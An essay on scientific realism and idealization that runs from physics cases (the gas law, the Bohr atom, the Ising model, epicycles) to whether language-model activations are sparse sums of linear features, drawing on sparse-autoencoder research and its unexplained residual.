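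The rule may be too strong. Vickers himself worried that one can keep weakening a claim until only mathematical structure remains, which would turn selective realism into structural realism. The philosopher Kyle Stanford doubts that realists can safely stop at structure. In 1897 Francis Galton proposed that a person inherits a quarter of their make-up from each parent, an eighth from each pair of grandparents and so on. Modern geneticists can recover Galton's average results for a population, but they don't regard those fractions as important to the structure of inheritance.

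### McMullin's Galilean idealization

In 1985 Ernan McMullin asked why scientists may rely on a model they know to be false, whereas selective realists ask which parts of a rejected theory were true. He was answering Nancy Cartwright, who had argued that explanation has little to do with truth. McMullin observed that modellers who leave out complications can often put them back one at a time. If the model's predictions improve as they do, its success probably did not depend on the omissions. He thought that if scientists can keep using a model to work out how to correct it, the model must fit the real structure fairly well.

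McMullin distinguished these corrections from adjustments that merely fit the data. He was suspicious of renormalization, which physicists used to remove infinities from quantum field theory, because they could not at first justify it theoretically.

McMullin's main example of a model that improved through correction was the Bohr atom. Physicists corrected its assumptions that the nucleus was stationary and the electron slow, but they later abandoned the orbit to which they had applied both corrections. Anyone who applied his criterion to the whole model in 1916 would have predicted that it would last longer than it did.

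Luo and Chua review several other critics. Michael Weisberg took the goal of Galilean idealization to be a complete representation of the real system, which nobody ever has. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan argued that scientists do not build models by starting with the whole world and removing parts, so there are no steps they could reverse. Angela Potochnik argued that idealizations are "rampant and unchecked", and that some are permanent because scientists do not aim to remove them. Collin Rice added that assumptions can be so entangled that no one can correct them separately.

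The history of the gas law supports Knuuttila and Morgan. Engineers had a formula that worked, and van der Waals had to discover that it lacked two quantities, his constants a and b. Nobody had set them to zero and later restored them. But this history concerns how scientists arrive at a model. Once they know about a and b, they can check when it is safe to ignore them.

### Checks that need no complete description

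Luo and Chua concede that physicists never fully reverse a model's idealizations. They point out that if justifying a model required this, nobody in the 1920s could have justified using the Bohr model, because nobody knew what was inside a proton. They propose a weaker standard, that a model is partly justified if it comes close, in the respects that matter for its purpose, to something physicists have reason to think is more realistic. That can be another idealized model or a body of measurements.

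An intra-model check varies a parameter within one family of models, as with a and b. It works when the ratio between the simple formula and the fuller one approaches 1 in some limit, as it does when θ replaces sin θ for small angles. For a pendulum, this replacement overstates the force that pulls it back by about 0.13 per cent at 5 degrees and 42 per cent at 80 degrees. Galileo missed this difference when he said that the two pendulums keep the same time.

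Having a parameter that can be shrunk to zero doesn't guarantee that results approach those at zero. Cosmologists can use a number called the cosmological constant to describe a universe whose expansion is accelerating. As they shrink it towards zero, the energy of gravitational waves does not approach the value for a universe without it. Bohr's radiationless electron had a similar problem, since restoring even a little radiation made the atom collapse.

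An inter-model check compares families of models that no single parameter connects. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild found the first exact description of a black hole, which is perfectly spherical. It contains a horizon, from which nothing can return, and a singularity, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. For decades many physicists suspected that both appeared only because of the assumed symmetry. In 1965 Roger Penrose proved, without assuming any symmetry, that some paths through spacetime must end if a region traps light in a certain way. Demetrios Christodoulou showed in 2009 that such regions form under quite general conditions. Luo and Chua call this conceptual continuity, because the approaches define "singularity" differently but use it for the same breakdown.

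The comparison can also be between two fields of physics. Physicists can define the energy of a gravitational wave precisely only in an imaginary universe that is flat at infinity. Henrique Gomes and Carlo Rovelli argued in 2024 that this definition is nearly right at large finite distances, for the same reason that the corresponding definition works for radio waves. This check is weaker because two fields can share equations without sharing causes, and Luo and Chua accept that people can dispute the physical similarity.

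In a measurement check, physicists track a model's predictions as they refine it. Each refinement should reduce the residual, the difference between prediction and measurement, and the predictions should approach the measurements in more and more settings. Patterns in the residual can guide the next correction. For example, if the error in a planet's predicted position repeats at regular intervals, the missing cause probably does too.

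Luo and Chua illustrate this with the Moon. The long axis of its orbit turns by about 3.04 degrees a month, but the first calculations from Newton's law of gravity gave only half of that. Alexis Clairaut found in 1749 that the error came from stopping the calculation too early. In its modern form, the main part of the result is a series in m, the length of the month divided by that of the year, or about 0.0748:

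turn per month = 360° × (3m²/4 + 225m³/32 + 4071m⁴/128 + …)

The first term gives 1.51 degrees, two terms give 2.57, three give 2.93 and four give 3.04. Nobody adjusts anything to get these totals, because astronomers know m from the lengths of the month and the year.

Luo and Chua disagree with McMullin, arguing that a long record of such convergence is good evidence even without a theoretical justification. When Freeman Dyson extended the quantum theory of electrons and light in 1949, he said that its justification lay in its success in applications. The theoretical explanation of renormalization, the method he used, came in the 1970s.

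They explain persuasively when physicists may use a model, but they say less about whether the things it posits exist. They say that physicists had some justification for using the Bohr model but lost it when they could not correct the model's remaining errors for other atoms, and that physicists still use it as a first approximation for hydrogen. A physicist who passed every one of their checks for hydrogen in 1916 would have been right to trust the energies the model predicted, but wrong to believe that the electron follows the orbit it describes.

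### Five candidate marks

A mark is a property that might indicate whether physicists will keep or abandon an assumption or a posit. The debate and the physics cases suggest five, though they are not an established test:

- People know that the assumption is false while they are using it.
- It has a correction parameter.
- Corrections shrink the residual in settings other than the one that prompted them.
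- Someone can measure the posit, or the size of the correction, by a method that does not rely on the model.
- The central quantity keeps its role in the theory that replaces the model.

The table applies them to seven individual assumptions, because the caloric theory and the Bohr atom each contained some that survived and some that did not.

| Assumption | Known to be false in use? | Correction parameter | Corrections work in new settings? | Independent measurement? | Central quantity keeps its role? | Fate |
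|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane: no friction | Yes | Friction coefficient | Yes, on other slopes | Yes, on a level surface | Yes, acceleration | Kept |
| Gas: molecules do not interact | Not by most early users | a and b | Yes, condensation | Yes, size of molecules | Yes, molecular motion | Kept |
| Caloric: heat is conserved | No, though Carnot came to doubt it | Work done, W/J | Yes, engines and friction | Yes, J in water, mercury and iron | Partly, energy took over | Kept where little work is done |
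| Caloric: heat is a fluid | No | None that leads to molecular motion | No | No | No | Abandoned |
| Bohr: nucleus at rest | Yes | Mass ratio, m/M | Yes, deuterium | Yes, known masses | Yes, energy levels | Kept |
| Bohr: electron is slow | Yes | Speed ratio, v/c | Yes, ionized helium | Yes, from e, h and c | Yes, energy levels | Kept |
| Bohr: electron follows a definite path | Not at first, doubted by 1922 | None | No, neutral helium | No | No | Abandoned as a posit |

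Physicists can keep an assumption without knowing that it is false, as the gas law and the conservation of heat show. Knowing that it is false also does not guarantee that they will keep it. In 1861 Maxwell proposed a mechanical model of the ether with small wheels between rotating cells. He did not believe that the wheels existed, and physicists still dropped them.

Whether an idealization had a correction parameter matches its fate in every row of the table, but partly because the rows separate the right assumptions. In 1916 a physicist could have said that the orbit had a parameter, its eccentricity, and that changing it had brought the calculations into line with Stark's measurements. But changing the eccentricity changed only the shape of the path. The assumption that the electron had a path at all had no parameter, and every correction relied on it, so the success of the corrections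 could not test it. The orbit fits Kitcher's category of presuppositional posits well, although Bohr would surely have considered it a working posit.

Corrections that work in new settings are stronger evidence, but whether they work depends on which settings people try. The corrections to Bohr's orbits worked for ionized helium, which, like hydrogen, has one electron, but failed for neutral helium.

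Independent measurement settled the long dispute over atoms. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin measured the number of molecules in a mole by several unrelated methods, and their similar results persuaded most sceptics. An independent experiment can still mislead if it tests something that a false assumption shares with a true one, as Stern and Gerlach's did.

Whether a quantity keeps its role is the most informative of the five marks, but it is the least useful in advance because it can't be checked until there is a successor theory. The best substitute is to compare different accounts of the same system while all are still in use, as Penrose did for black holes.

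### The Ising model

A model may lack a useful correction parameter and still survive. In 1920 Wilhelm Lenz proposed a crude picture of a magnet, which his student Ernst Ising analysed. Each site of a regular grid holds a number s that is either +1 or −1, and the energy is

E = −J × (sum of s × s′ over all neighbouring pairs)

so neighbours prefer to match. In this formula J is the strength of their interaction. Real atomic magnets can usually point in any direction, and most physicists thought the model irrelevant to them. When Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional version in 1944, others treated it as a mathematical curiosity. C. N. Yang recalled that people who worked on it were said to have caught the "Ising disease".

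The model's recovery began with fluids. If +1 means that a molecule occupies the site and −1 that the site is empty, the grid becomes a rough picture of a gas that can condense. Near the critical point, at the critical temperature, the pressure follows a power law:

(p − p_c) is proportional to (V − V_c)^δ

Van der Waals's equation gives δ = 3. Expanding it around the critical point yields

p/p_c = 1 − (3/2)(V/V_c − 1)³ + …

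in which neither a nor b appears, so no choice of these constants can change the exponent. In 1964 measurements suggested a δ of about 4.2, and a calculation from the Ising model gave 5.20, with an uncertainty of 0.15. Luo and Chua count this as a success for the Ising model over its rivals. The margin was small, since van der Waals's exponent was too low by 1.2 and Ising's too high by 1.0. Later work is more convincing. Better calculations brought the model's value down to 4.79, and better experiments on fluids moved the measured value up to about 4.8.

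In the 1970s physicists explained why such a crude model could do this. Close to the critical point, density fluctuations extend across enormous numbers of molecules, and the exponents no longer depend on the details of how neighbours interact. Adding those details changes the critical temperature but not δ, the quantity the model predicted well. The model was originally meant to describe ordinary magnets, but it still did so poorly. George Benedek had concluded this in 1966 from five years of experiments.

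Adjusting the parameters of van der Waals's equation cannot correct its wrong value for the critical exponent δ, yet physicists kept that equation too. They use it away from the critical point, where its errors are moderate. An error of this kind therefore limits where people can use a model, but doesn't necessarily lead them to abandon it.

### Epicycles

Epicycles show how little a shrinking residual can mean. In the astronomy of Ptolemy, who wrote in the second century AD, a planet moves round a small circle, the epicycle, while the centre of that circle moves round a larger one. Ptolemy managed with one epicycle for most planets, and the popular story of astronomers piling circle upon circle is mostly a myth. But it would have been possible, because a sum of circular motions can approach any closed path as closely as one likes. In modern notation the sum is

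position = c₁e^(iω₁t) + c₂e^(iω₂t) + c₃e^(iω₃t) + …

where each c sets the size and starting point of a circle and each ω its speed of rotation.

Suppose a planet moved in a square. A circle of radius 1, plus one of radius 1/9 that turns backwards three times as fast, gives a square with rounded corners. The corners are 1.25 times as far from the centre as the midpoints of the sides, compared with 1.41 times for a true square. Adding enough circles, of radius 1/25, 1/49 and so on, makes the path almost exactly square. Adding circles would improve the fit to any path, so the improvement is no evidence that planets move on circles. By contrast, the series for the Moon's orbit had no adjustable constants and could have converged on the wrong number.

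A correction's success in a new setting therefore counts for little unless physicists have fixed its constants elsewhere. The virial series for gases meets this condition because they can calculate its coefficients from the forces between molecules.

One part of Ptolemy's system survived in a different form. For Mars, the ratio of his small circle, the epicycle, to his large one was 39.5 to 60, or 0.658. The ratio of the Earth's orbital radius to Mars's is 0.656. The epicycle represented the Earth's motion, which Ptolemy attributed to Mars. Astronomers stopped treating the epicycle as physically real but kept its relative size as the ratio between the two orbits.

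### Hindsight

Stanford's main objection to selective realism also threatens the five marks. Realists use the present theory to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so the two answers are almost certain to agree. He says a useful test must be one that people could have applied at the time.

Scientists have been poor judges of which ideas their theories needed. Lavoisier thought a fluid of heat almost unavoidable. Maxwell insisted in 1873 that energy travelling between bodies must reside in a material medium. In 1892 August Weismann argued that different kinds of cells must contain different hereditary material, since otherwise nothing could explain why they differ. Biologists now know that most cells in a body carry the same genes and differ in which ones are active. Even with hindsight, realists disagree about the ether. Kitcher thinks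 it contributed nothing to the success of the theories that included it, while Psillos thinks it was crucial and that the word "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field.

Psillos replies that we can find the sources of a theory's success without consulting its successor. In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounted for 531 arcseconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, leaving about 43 unexplained. Einstein accepted the 531 before he had a theory that could explain the rest, and he required his own theory to recover Newton's law in the appropriate limit.

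Part of the disagreement comes from treating two judgements as one. Lavoisier, Maxwell and Weismann each claimed that nothing else could produce the effect, a judgement that depends on which alternatives a person can imagine. Anyone can check whether a calculation uses a particular premise by reading the calculation. In 1823 Poisson obtained the speed of sound without any theory of heat, and Bohr's own 1913 paper derived the Rydberg constant from large orbits alone. In both cases, people could see while the theory was still accepted that one of its best successes gave little support to the assumption physicists later dropped.

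This test can wrongly reject things that are real, such as atoms. Critics of atomism concluded that atoms were unnecessary because they could derive many results about gases and heat from equations that did not mention them. A derivation that leaves out a posit shows only that evidence for the posit has to come from somewhere else, as Perrin's evidence for atoms did. Checking whether a posit can be measured independently is therefore more useful in advance than only searching for idle parts.

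### A few famous cases

Four examples from physics, however detailed, do not show how often idealizations with a given mark are kept or abandoned. Peter Lewis made a related criticism of the pessimistic induction in 2001. Suppose 20 of 1,000 theories are true, and every true theory succeeds while only 5 per cent of the false ones do. Then 20 true theories and 49 false ones succeed, so most successful theories are false even though success is a good test of truth. If 500 of the theories were true, 500 true theories and 25 false ones would succeed. A list of successful but false theories, like Laudan's, cannot show which situation we are in.

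In 2013 Moti Mizrahi tried to avoid hand-picked examples by collecting 124 things called theories and drawing 40 at random. Scientists accepted about 72 per cent of the 40, had abandoned 15 per cent and were still debating 12 per cent. These figures show that the choice of sample matters a great deal, but they don't refute the pessimist, who expects later scientists to abandon many theories accepted now.

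The sample in the table is also biased, because textbooks preserve idealizations that worked and historians write about failures that were once impressive. Idealizations that failed quickly appear in neither. One well-documented exception can still show that a mark is not necessary or not sufficient, and several of the cases are such exceptions. Estimating how much a mark raises the chance of survival would take a large sample of assumptions chosen before anyone knew their fates, and no such sample exists for these five marks.

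## The proposal that networks are built from linear features, 2013–2024

Physicists abandoned caloric and the Bohr orbit long ago, but nobody yet knows whether the claim that a network's activity is a sparse sum of linear features will be kept, so the marks can be applied to it without hindsight. Researchers arrived at the claim's assumptions over about a decade. The evidence that features have fixed directions and add up is older and stronger than the evidence that there is a definite list of them.

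### Word arithmetic

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, a network that learns to guess a missing word from the words around it. It has a single hidden layer, typically of about 300 neurons (Grindrod 2026, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*). The strengths of the connections from each word to that layer form a list of numbers, the word's vector. After training, words with similar meanings have nearby vectors.

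Mikolov's group also found that differences between vectors followed patterns of meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a point near "queen". Similar sums worked for other pairs, such as "uncle" and "aunt". In a simplified version with one coordinate for royalty and one for gender,

king − man + woman = (1, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (1, −1) = queen

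Real word vectors have no such labelled coordinates, and the sums are only roughly right. The group's best design answered 55 per cent of a set of puzzles about meaning correctly. The scoring also excluded the three words in the question as answers. Without that rule, the nearest word to the result is often "king" itself. Still, nobody had trained the network specifically to represent gender as a direction. The hidden layer only averages its inputs, which may have favoured such patterns, so the result is weaker evidence about larger networks with more complicated calculations.

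### Invented features

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, asked in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) when a network would store more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress lists of numbers, each number representing an invented feature, and then reconstruct the lists. The networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions when the features were often nonzero, but stored more when the features were usually zero. The extra features fit because their directions were not all perpendicular. Five features in two dimensions could form a regular pentagon.

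Shi and colleagues give the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Suppose each has strength 1 when present and 0 otherwise, and the network stores them as h = f₁ − f₂. A linear readout, which can only multiply h and add a constant, leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. A readout that sets negative numbers to zero does better. It takes h as the strength of feature 1 and −h as the strength of feature 2, and it fails only when both are present, because h is then zero. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the unexplained share of the variance is

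p²/(p(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p)

This is 11 per cent when p is 0.1 and 1 per cent when p is 0.01. When p is one half it is 100 per cent, which is no better than always guessing the average.

These experiments show what a network does with sparse features once it has them. Every activation in the toy networks was a sum of feature directions by construction, so the results can't show that language models contain such features.

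### Dictionaries from language models

In 2023 two groups trained sparse autoencoders on language models. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues used the small, open Pythia models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, most of which responded to several unrelated things. Their main dictionary had 4,096 directions, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

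In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The best-known direction responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers artificially raised its strength, the model began to bring up the bridge unprompted and eventually claimed to be the bridge. Grindrod points out that such steering uses strengths that would not normally occur and often makes a model produce nonsense, but accepts that it suggests the feature has a causal role. The direction also responded to images of the bridge, as elsiejang1 recounts in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*. This result is more impressive than the steering, because the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text.

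Researchers choose the number of directions in these dictionaries before training, so a dictionary's size is not a count of what the network contains. About two-thirds of the 34 million directions never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Yet the largest dictionary also seemed too small. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton's group found features for only about 60 per cent of them. They speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find.

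### Description or convenience

The first mark is whether people know an assumption is false while they use it. Elhage's group wrote that it would be "very convenient" if each neuron matched one understandable feature, but knew that real neurons often do not. They suggested that a real network simulates a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. In Norton's terms, the larger network is an idealization, an imaginary system that the real one partly resembles. They also tentatively defined a feature as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network.

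But they treated the features as real. They suggested making networks safer by listing all the features and checking each one, which makes sense only if a complete list exists. Templeton's guess about undiscovered features also assumes that a network has a definite set of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) quotes similar language from two reviews of the field. One describes a search for "ground truth network features", and the other describes the hope of carving networks "at their joints".

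Convenience is part of the reason researchers treat features as linear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. Researchers may assume this because they think it is true of networks, or because it gives results that people can understand. The second reason resembles a physicist's reason for ignoring friction.

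Researchers have generally offered the sparse sum as an approximate description, allowing for a residual but believing that the terms in the sum exist. Boyle's readers had much the same attitude to his law, which was kept, but Lavoisier had it towards caloric, which was abandoned. The first mark is therefore little help in predicting whether the sparse sum will be kept.

### Strong and weak hypotheses

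Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes two claims. The weak hypothesis is that "some or many" of the features a network uses are directions in its activation space, and the strong hypothesis is that all or the vast majority are. Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, thinks there is considerable evidence for the weak hypothesis. Finding more examples of linear features does little to confirm the strong one.

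He distinguishes both from monosemanticity, the further assumption that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation. A network could store everything as directions without satisfying this assumption. For example, a direction might act like a counter in a computer program, which records how many times a step has run. The counter has a definite job, but it need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so a researcher who looked only at those would struggle to interpret it. Only the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity together imply that a long enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely.

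Smith doubts the strong hypothesis because a system can know something without storing a statement of it, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player who moves knights correctly need not look up a rule about knights each time, and if every rule required another rule for applying it, the process would never end. The chess program AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it prefers a move because of a very deep search, some variable records the decision, but the program may not record the reasons anywhere. On this view, Claude 3 Sonnet might be able to name a London borough without having a direction for it.

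Defenders of the strong hypothesis can reply that a layer first takes weighted sums of the activation it receives. Each weighted sum measures the activation along one direction, so information encoded as directions is the easiest for the layer to use. This gives good reason to expect many linear features, but other forms are possible, and a network can use information stored in its weights without representing it in an activation.

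If the weak hypothesis is true and the strong one false, linear features exist but do not explain everything, just as the pull of the other planets accounts for only part of the rotation of Mercury's orbit.

### The argument from success

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend realism about features by applying the no-miracles argument twice. A trained network makes good predictions about data it has never seen, so its internal variables probably correspond to things in the world. Similarly, if a researcher's explanation predicts the network's activations at every layer and still holds when experiments alter them, it probably matches the network's computation. They also conclude that each network has one ideal explanation. They do not insist that features are directions.

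The Bohr atom is a counterexample to the general argument, but less clearly to this version. Sommerfeld's theory gave the right energies for hydrogen but the wrong list of permitted jumps between energy levels, so a test of every step would have exposed the error. Requiring agreement at every step is the best part of their case, but it also limits how many explanations the argument supports. Their example of success is a small network that adds numbers the way hours add on a clock face, which Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed in 2023. They concede that some other explanations fit less well layer by layer.

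Sparse autoencoders are trained to reproduce a network's activations, so it is not surprising that they can, just as enough epicycles will fit any orbit. Evidence for linear features has to come from results that the autoencoders were not trained to produce, such as a feature's response to images of the Golden Gate Bridge.

The claim that there is one ideal explanation is more doubtful. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* objects that a network may not implement a unique, clean algorithm. For example, a layer that multiplies a number by six in one step can be described as doubling and then tripling, or as tripling and then doubling, and nothing in the layer favours either description. If features are the basic steps of an algorithm, and several algorithms describe the network equally well, there is no definite list of features.

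### One decomposition or several

Williams and colleagues think that researchers should stop assuming a neural network has a single correct decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on the question, and don't treat one level as more real than the others. Williams and colleagues therefore want to judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

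Chemists could not have used the same standard to keep caloric. The fluid supported many good predictions, but the standard also includes intervention, and caloric failed that part in Joule's experiments on expanding air. The biological comparison does have a weakness, because organs consist of cells, so descriptions of organs and cells fit together, while two dictionaries that divide the same activation differently may not.

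In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) tried to find out which view researchers already hold. Culcu distinguishes structural realism, the view that science discovers structures that exist in nature, from structural idealism, the view that people impose structures to organize experience and make predictions. Two further positions differ over whether the parts of a structure exist in their own right. Culcu classified three of five papers under structural idealism and none under structural realism.

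This is weak evidence about linear features, because one person did all the classifying, chose the papers partly because they were easy to follow, and included none about sparse features. The early papers on sparse autoencoders would probably be classified differently. Culcu treats words such as "uncover" and "reveal" as signs that authors think they are discovering something, and the titles of Cunningham's and Templeton's papers contain the similar words "find" and "extracting".

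### A field in crisis

The historian Thomas Kuhn held that a mature science works within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts and methods, until unexplained results accumulate and cause a crisis. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, applies this idea to interpretability. In elsiejang1's summary of his account, researchers in the first wave looked for a feature in each neuron, and the approach faltered when they found neurons that responded to both cats and cars. The second wave began in 2022 and looked for features in directions instead. Sharkey, a co-author of Cunningham's 2023 paper, thinks this wave is now in crisis too.

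Sharkey proposes dividing up a network's weights instead of its activations. The basic parts would then be mechanisms, pieces of the weights that researchers can remove without changing the network's output on inputs where they are not needed. A feature would be only a property of the input that triggers a mechanism. This would change what the theory says networks are made of, as the kinetic theory did for heat when it replaced caloric with moving molecules. Sharkey calls his post "vague and handwavy" and does not claim that the new method is mature.

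Kuhn's scheme also gives no way to tell which anomalies are fatal. Bohr corrected his model to fit ionized helium, but nobody could make it fit neutral helium. So we can't tell which anomalies for sparse features are fatal until someone has tried to correct them.

Others doubt that there was ever a paradigm. *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, an essay from July 2024, includes a joke about a researcher who measures entropy without knowing the concept. The quantity rises when a system is warmer and also when two different gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it "must be polysemantic", though entropy has one meaning that covers both cases. Similarly, a direction in a network that seems to mix unrelated things could track one property for which nobody yet has a concept.

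### Meanings without parts

Sparse autoencoders also suggest that a language model may represent the meaning of "king" as a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader. One argument for this is that an autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding up features, so the features must be its parts. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable and we could rebuild words from them, but the columns would not be parts of the words' meanings.

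Grindrod then uses Bricken's dictionary to look at the word "growing" in the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*. Four features respond noticeably: one for forms of "grow", one for the ending "-ing", one that seems to concern the first person and the passage of time, and one for verbs about the body. They describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but the "grow" feature carries almost all of the core meaning, so the others do little to break that meaning into simpler parts.

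The alternative is holism, the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. In a language model, this relation is nearness in activation space. On this view, features are extra items in the same web of similarities. Grindrod acknowledges a weak point, which is that a web needs separate items, but there are always more directions between any two. The proposed answer is that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning". This relies on human intuitions about meaning, which a network need not share. Holism also does not settle whether the network computes with particular directions, so it does not show that features are like caloric.

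### Where the physics comparison could break

Regnault had to build better instruments to show that Boyle's law was inexact, and nobody could list the positions of all the molecules in a gas. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, know every weight of the networks they study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who knows the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can move each atom at will. Researchers can therefore compute the residual of a sparse sum exactly for any input, and they can replace the real activation with the sum to see how the output changes.

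A network's computation can be calculated exactly, so researchers can't attribute small disagreements to measurement error, as Boyle and Bohr could. Van der Waals had to discover that molecules attract one another, whereas the complete list of a network's operations is already available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this list the straightforward explanation, and they don't consider it a good one. A model with a billion weights does roughly a billion multiplications for each token, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a list of them. Researchers want a shorter description. They can use the exact calculation to measure how much a description leaves out, but not to decide which description to prefer.

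Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording illustrated the problem with a simulated microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. They removed its transistors one at a time and found some whose removal stopped only the game *Donkey Kong* from running, but engineers would not describe these as *Donkey Kong* transistors.

People also build neural networks, so an engineer can design one whose activations really are sparse sums, as Elhage's group did, whereas an experimenter cannot switch off the attraction between carbon dioxide molecules. The closest case in the history of physics is Stevin's balance, which a careful craftsman could build to fit the theory. Researchers might therefore build future networks that fit the sparse-sum description even if present ones do not. Training also complicates the argument from success. Because training discards whatever predicts badly, a network's success on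 its training data is to be expected, and only its success on new data needs explaining.

The most important difference may be that a gas molecule is not about anything, whereas a feature is supposed to stand for something. Williams and colleagues separate the vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and complain that researchers use "feature" for both. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an activation represents a property only if it meets three conditions:

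- It carries information about the property.
- The network uses that information.
- An experimenter can make the network mistake an input for one that has the property, by copying the relevant activity from another input.

The third condition has no counterpart for molecules, which cannot be mistaken.

A claim about a feature can therefore be wrong because the direction isn't a unit that the network uses, or because it is such a unit but has the wrong label. In the *Moby-Dick* example, the automatic label for the body feature was "physical actions and states involving force or effort", but the examples that activated it most strongly were verbs about body parts, such as eyes fluttering shut. Grindrod concluded that the label was probably inaccurate. A label can be corrected without changing the direction or the residual.

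## Errors and corrections in linear decompositions, 2024–2026

To apply the second and third marks to linear features, we need to know whether the sparse sum has a correction parameter and whether corrections shrink its residual in new settings. Since 2024, researchers have measured that residual in detail and found representations that single directions describe poorly.

### The part that does not shrink

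Larger dictionaries leave less of the variance in activations unexplained, but Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that the unexplained share approached a constant above zero as their dictionaries grew. They speculated that activations have a component, such as random noise, with denser structure than a sparse sum. Interpretability researchers call the unexplained variance "dark matter".

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the residual itself. They took ready-made autoencoders for three open language models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages of text. For each autoencoder they looked for the matrix B that best predicts the residual r from the activation h:

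r = Bh + s

They called Bh the linear error and the remainder s the nonlinear error. They fitted B on 150,000 of the activations and tested it on the rest.

The residual had a pattern, since B accounted for between 15 and 72 per cent of its variance, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary. The residual's squared length was easier to predict, at 70 to 95 per cent. Shrinkage explains at most some of the linear error. An autoencoder that always rebuilt activations 10 per cent too short would produce a perfectly predictable residual, and the Gemma autoencoders do fall short by about that much. But if shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, and the measured cosine between the two was only about 0.5. Apparently the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some whole regions of activation space.

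For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 directions active on each token, a dictionary of n directions left

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

Adding the linear prediction Bh reduced this to about 0.122 at every size. The table splits the total accordingly.

| Directions in the dictionary | Total unexplained | Shrinks as the dictionary grows | Linear error that remains | Nonlinear error |
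|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 18.6% | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

The third column is consistent with larger dictionaries finding features that smaller ones lack. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant while the dictionary grew 64-fold, and larger dictionaries reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. The last row assumes that both trends continue. In some other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, but those layers had too few autoencoders to be sure.

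Three further tests suggest that the nonlinear error does not consist only of undiscovered features. The first relies on the fact that if an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, each either absent or present at a fixed strength, its squared length is the sum of the squared strengths, which a weighted sum of the activation's numbers can predict. Engels and colleagues could predict the squared length of whole activations almost perfectly, which supports the linear picture, but they did worse with the nonlinear error. For the other two tests, they trained new autoencoders on each part of the error, and the one trained on the nonlinear part did modestly worse on both. It left 59 per cent unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automated test.

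The third test suggests that the nonlinear error is not noise the network ignores. When the researchers replaced an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions got worse. Adding either part of the error back improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size.

### Two attempted remedies

An encoder can assign the wrong strengths even when the dictionary contains the right directions, as in the earlier example of three directions in a plane. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that finds strengths separately for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but lowered the nonlinear error only from 12.2 to 11.7 per cent, so the encoder is not the main source of the nonlinear error.

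The researchers' other remedy used the network's structure. The activation at layer 20 is the activation at layer 19 plus the outputs of two components, one that moves information between tokens and one that processes each token separately. The researchers tried to predict the error at layer 20 from the autoencoder reconstructions of these earlier pieces. Each of these reconstructions predicted 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 per cent of the whole error. The reconstruction at layer 20 predicted half of the nonlinear error, but the researchers warn that this is partly circular, because they obtained the nonlinear error by subtracting that reconstruction.

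Neither remedy did as well as Bohr's correction for the moving nucleus, which needed no fitted numbers. The matrix B has millions of fitted entries, and it shows where the autoencoder fails but not what the network is doing there.

### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) kept the assumption that activations are sparse sums of features but questioned whether each feature has a single direction. They grouped a dictionary's directions by similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for months and for years of the twentieth century. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

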